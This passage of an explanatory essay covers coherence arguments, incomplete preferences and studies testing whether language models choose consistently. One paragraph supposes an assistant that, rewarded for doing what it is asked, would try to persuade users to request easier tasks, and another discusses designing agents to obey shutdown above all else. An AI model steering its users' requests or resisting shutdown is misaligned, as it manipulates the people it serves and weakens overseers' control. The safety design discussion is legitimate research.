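| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they cannot rank anchovy against either of the other two toppings.

An invented example shows what they could gain. On 20 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it only for anchovy. On another 40 they have anchovy and can swap it only for pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they eat 20 mushroom pizzas and 40 anchovy pizzas. If John agrees never to use his veto, and David agrees to give up his on a random half of the 40 evenings, they eat 40 anchovy pizzas and 20 pepperoni pizzas. Replacing mushroom with pepperoni raises David's total from 140 to 160 and John's from 80 to 100.

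Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences. They acknowledge that the two eaters are strangely inconsistent, because they ignore the future when they trade but plan ahead when they make the contract. The eaters also need similar beliefs about which offers will come, or there may be no contract that both want.

An agent that planned for all 60 evenings at once could get the same benefit under Petersen's rule. It would discard the plan of always using both vetoes, because another plan gives both sides more. It could still leave anchovy and pepperoni unranked on other occasions. A short-sighted agent would miss the gain without noticing, so any pressure to change would have to come from outside. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or the training process might supply that pressure by shaping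 the agent in advance. This supports a weaker claim than the original coherence argument, because it depends on the process that produces the agent as well as on how capable the agent is.

### A weaker theorem

An agent with incomplete preferences must still meet some conditions to avoid losses. Bossert and Suzumura proved that at least one complete and transitive ranking agrees with all of an agent's preferences if and only if no cycle in those preferences contains a strict preference. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many decision theorists think rationality requires only that such a ranking exist, not that the agent adopt it.

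For choices under risk, a family of utility functions can replace a single one. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the family ranks them that way. Suppose the album is worth $1,000 less than the egg under one function and $1,000 more under another. Adding a dollar to the egg changes neither ranking, so the woman still has no preference. Adding more than $1,000 makes the egg rank higher under both. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* proves a theorem of this kind, in which the family is generally infinite.

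Such a theorem would still let us predict some choices. The woman will take the egg with a dollar over the egg alone, though we cannot tell whether she will take the egg or the album. If an agent's preferences have few gaps, we can predict its choices nearly as well as if it had a single utility function, but an agent with many gaps may behave quite differently from one that maximises such a function. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this one assumes axioms about preferences, so it doesn't show by itself that agents who avoid losses must satisfy them.

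### Is it worth avoiding every loss?

The second premise of the coherence argument, that advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies, is also open to doubt. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, concludes that the argument fails. According to a summary by Harris, he rejects the claims that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility.

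Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report Bales's point that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can be costly and bring only limited benefits. If an agent would need $5 worth of computing a day to make its choices fully consistent, and its inconsistencies cost it $1 a day on average, it would do better to tolerate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms.

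These drawbacks make an agent less likely to remove every inconsistency, but it might still remove the ones that cause large losses. It could then come close to maximising expected utility where the stakes are high and remain inconsistent elsewhere. Even if it were perfectly consistent, we could infer little about its goals unless we knew which features of outcomes it cared about, as Ngo argued with his example of the circular trip.

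Some researchers want to build AI systems with incomplete preferences on purpose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that earns a reward for doing whatever its user asks and adds up its rewards over time. It would have an incentive to persuade the user to ask for easier tasks. They suggest giving it complete preferences about how to carry out a given series of tasks, but leaving outcomes that involve different series unranked. It would then try to do each task well without trying to influence which tasks it gets. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

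Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that AI systems also need to recognise when people cannot compare two options. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that they cannot compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to a system learning from her choices. She may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, and the system would treat the change as an error.

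For the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues would also give up the continuity axiom. They propose that obeying a shutdown instruction take absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, so that no gain on those tasks could make up for disobeying. Suppose the agent prefers obeying and finishing its task to obeying with the task unfinished, and prefers either to disobeying. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. Absolute priority rules out any such gamble, because even a tiny chance of disobeying outweighs the benefit of finishing the task.

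## Language models tested for stable preferences

The coherence argument predicts how advanced artificial agents will choose, and researchers can begin to test that prediction on today's language models. They can present the same menu to a model thousands of times, because it keeps no memory of earlier trials unless the experimenter supplies one. A model generates text in small units called tokens, such as a word or a single letter. Before each token, it computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers with access to the scores can calculate the probability of "A" or "B" without repeating the question.

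At the usual setting, the ratio between the chances of two answers depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A) / P(B) = e^(score of A − score of B).

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this is a random utility model with the scores as utilities. If the scores stayed fixed, adding an option C could not change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B. But C becomes part of the text the model reads, so it may change the scores of A and B.

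### Adding an option

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested whether adding an option changes the odds between two existing ones. They used Jev-1.13.0, an online service that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. It sorted bank customers' messages and other requests by purpose, and news articles by topic. For each text, they measured the odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third label. They fixed their plan in advance, averaged over different orders of the labels, and made 299,463 calls to the service.

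Every kind of added label changed the odds. The researchers measured the change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio above, on texts where Jev had given both labels at least 5%. For customers' requests, a label from an unrelated subject typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23, even after they allowed for differences between identical calls. If the correct label starts at 70% and its rival at 30%, a shift of 0.2 takes the correct label to about 74% or 66%, depending on the direction. The unrelated label received only about 0.1% of the probability, so any probability that one original label lost must have gone to the other. Rajput and colleagues did not test regularity, but these figures imply that Jev violates it on at least some texts.

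Other shifts were more reasonable. When the researchers added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the correct label's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, because the paraphrase took probability mainly from the original wording. If the odds between the two original labels had stayed constant, the correct label would have fallen to about 49%, only because the wrong answer now appeared twice. A label that resembled the wrong answer also took probability mainly from it, as in the similarity effect. The experiment included no true decoys, since no label was better than another on some features and worse on others.

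Buchanan and Foster came closer to the classic experiments with investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and the standard deviation of that return, a measure of risk. Twelve models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic chose between two portfolios, then between the same two and a third that was worse than both, like Wedell's control decoy. The researchers scored the stability of the odds as

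2 / (1 + r),

where r is the factor by which the third portfolio changed the odds, counted so that it is never below 1. Constant odds score 1.

Average scores ran from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, which corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to a change of 17%. Even a fifteenfold change may have little effect on choices. If a model favours one portfolio by 1,000 to 1 and the odds fall to 65 to 1, it still picks that portfolio more than 98% of the time. Buchanan and Foster found that the ranking of portfolios stayed fairly stable, so the changes mattered mainly when two portfolios were almost equally attractive.

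The one test here with standard decoys used simulated consumers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave GPT-4.1 a real person's answers to over 500 questions and had it answer new questions as that person. They compared 501 people with their simulated "twins" on newly written choices of printers, televisions and phone plans. The people showed the decoy effect (log-odds coefficient 0.18, p = 0.01), while the twins' estimate was negative but not significant (−0.24, p = 0.10). The twins also showed a reversed compromise effect (−0.54, p < 0.001), while the people showed no clear compromise effect.

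The twins chose the target far more often than people did overall, which left a decoy less room to raise its share. They were also imitating shoppers, so the result is better evidence of how GPT-4.1 predicts people's choices than of any preferences of its own. The new materials also matter, because a test that reused textbook decoy examples could be distorted if the model had seen them in training. In another of the studies, the twins showed a strong default effect with the original text of a famous organ-donation experiment, but no clear effect in a modified experiment on green energy, although people showed one there. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had seen the famous experiment in its training data.

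### The order of the options

A model may prefer an option because it comes first, which is a different fault from changing its mind when a third option appears. Buchanan and Foster offered each model two identical portfolios, and most strongly favoured one of the two positions. They also gave seven models the same pairs in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position each time, whichever portfolio was there:

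- never, when one portfolio was better in both respects;
- in 14% of pairs, when one offered a higher return at higher risk;
- in 42% of pairs, when the two were about equally attractive by the model's own standards.

Asking four of the models to reason before answering did not remove the bias, and in all four it became stronger.

The researchers corrected for position by averaging over both orders. If the log-odds in favour of a portfolio are 1.5 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the preference is 1.0 and coming first adds 0.5. They used a similar correction for menus of three, so order alone should not explain the unstable odds. Across all twelve models, the correlation between position bias and unstable odds is only about 0.24, although the researchers suggest the two are closely related because some of the models with the strongest position bias also had the least stable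 odds. Gemma 2 9B had unstable odds despite little position bias, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had fairly stable odds despite an extreme position bias.

### One ranking, several or none

The best evidence for stable preferences comes from Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. For each model, they fitted separate rankings for religions, animals, countries and policies to some of its choices. These 28 rankings predicted the remaining choices correctly 94.4% of the time on average. Because the rankings were separate, the result does not show that one utility function covers everything a model might choose.

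Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the rankings affect what models do. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. A panel of other language models compared the entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2% of the decided comparisons against entries written for a low-ranked one, no better than chance. When models were instead told directly to try harder, their entries won 76.8%. Perhaps the models did not treat the promised funding as real. But they did respond to some consequences, since their work got worse when the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful.

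Two other studies found choices that a single utility function does not fit. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models with downloadable weights compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. Their test assumes that each item has one fixed score plus random noise independent of the noise on other items. Under that assumption, a model that picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed a cycle. It would sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

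Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on a different one each time. Allowing up to five rankings often predicted new comparisons better than a single ranking. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit settled on one ranking even though the choices had also broken the rule, so this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers acknowledge that a single ranking with related errors could produce similar results. The rankings also don't necessarily express values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking of 50 American cities by population put Denver 41st, while two of its other rankings put it third, which looks more like confusion.

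In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of someone's preferences and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model answers $400 for one flight and $460 for another, and the tickets cost $350 and $380. The first flight is then worth $50 more than its price and the second $80 more, so the second could cost another $30 before the traveller became indifferent. The researchers also asked the models separately how much more the second option could cost. Depending on the model, this answer clearly disagreed with the amount implied by the individual valuations in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, and in one to six of them the two methods implied opposite choices. When the researchers fitted the best single set of values to all the answers,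 the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels.

These results are compatible because the studies used different standards. A model that picks A over B and B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time, breaks Chawla and colleagues' rule, yet the ranking A-B-C still matches the more frequent choice in every pair. Prices are a stricter test because the sizes of the differences between options must agree, as well as the options' order. The models also estimated prices that someone else would pay, whereas in the other studies they gave their own judgements.

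Averaging can also make choices look more consistent than they are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and versions of Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok which of two moral violations was worse. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, covering six groups of violations in two orders each. In 60% of the sets, the more probable answers formed a ranking. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order changed the ranking or how the answers failed to form one. But when the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the model's individual sets.

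Only 22% of the sets fitted a mixture of several rankings, which counts against Chawla and colleagues' explanation. In a mixture, if A ranks above B 95% of the time and B above C 95% of the time, then A must rank above C at least 90% of the time. A model that picks A over C only 55% of the time does not fit a mixture, even though its more probable answers form a ranking. After averaging, four of the five models passed this test as well. Chawla and colleagues fitted their rankings to answers pooled over four wordings and both orders, so some of the rankings they found may reflect differences between prompts. But the two studies used different models and questions, so they do not contradict each other directly.

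### Larger and newer models

If agents become more coherent as they become more capable, larger models should do better on these tests. Buchanan and Foster's results allow five comparisons within a family of models. Responsiveness here means how strongly a model's scores change with a difference in value between portfolios.

| Smaller or older model → larger or newer one | Stability of the odds (1 = constant) | Transitive sets of three | Responsiveness |
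|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 0.920 → 0.763 | 99.4% → 100% | 0.04 → 0.16 |
| Qwen 3 8B → 14B | 0.644 → 0.322 | 95.7% → 98.3% | 0.31 → 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B → Gemma 4 31B | 0.327 → 0.122 | 98.6% → 96.8% | 0.25 → 1.48 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 0.586 → 0.301 | 100% → 100% | 0.49 → 0.38 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku → Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.498 → 0.503 | 85.7% → 100% | 0.39 → 0.28 |

Transitivity improved in three families, but most of the smaller models had little room to improve. The odds became less stable in four families, though this may not count against the prediction, because a model that reacts more strongly to everything will also show larger changes in its odds. A rough way to adjust for this is to convert each stability score back into a shift in log-odds and divide it by responsiveness. The adjusted scores show no clear trend. The larger model looks steadier than the smaller one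 in the Llama and Gemma families, about equally steady in Qwen, and less steady in GPT and Claude.

The other studies' results are also mixed. Chawla and colleagues needed about two rankings to describe Gemma 3 12B's moral choices but only one for the newer and larger Gemma 4 31B. For jokes, they needed one ranking for the older model and three for the newer one. Claude Opus 4.8 had six reversals between the two kinds of price, the most of any model Ford and colleagues tested, while GPT-5.5 had one, among the fewest.

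None of these studies followed a model as it became more capable, and models within a family differ in more than size. The coherence argument also relies on avoidable losses pushing agents to be consistent, but these models lost nothing by answering inconsistently. The incentive experiment raises another problem. The argument is about what agents do, and a model could rank outcomes consistently when asked but still not work towards the ones it ranks highest.

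### Coherence as a design choice

Developers could also train for coherence directly, whatever a model's general ability. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios according to a utility function they had picked. They penalised it for favouring a position, for choosing in cycles, and for changing its odds of choosing one portfolio over another when a worse third one was added. They trained one version to be nearly indifferent to risk and another to be more cautious. On new menus, both versions matched their targets closely, and the position bias almost disappeared.

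The penalties had mixed effects on the other measures. For the cautious target, they raised the stability of the odds from 0.587 under an earlier training method to 0.800, still below the original model's 0.920. Transitivity fell from 99.9% to 95.8%. For the other target, stability rose from 0.355 to 0.948, though the researchers had also changed the training data and the strength of the scores. They tested only portfolios, so the results do not show whether a model trained this way would be more consistent about anything else.

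How much the odds move also depends on how a system scores its options. Rajput and colleagues found that the odds hardly moved for Kev-4B, which scores each label separately. They moved more for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which read all the labels in one prompt, than for Jev. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label made its scores almost independent of the list. But choosing the label with the highest "yes" score gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than showing Jev the whole list. Perhaps the list helps Jev tell overlapping labels apart. If so, training that rewards only correct answers could make a model more sensitive to which options are listed.
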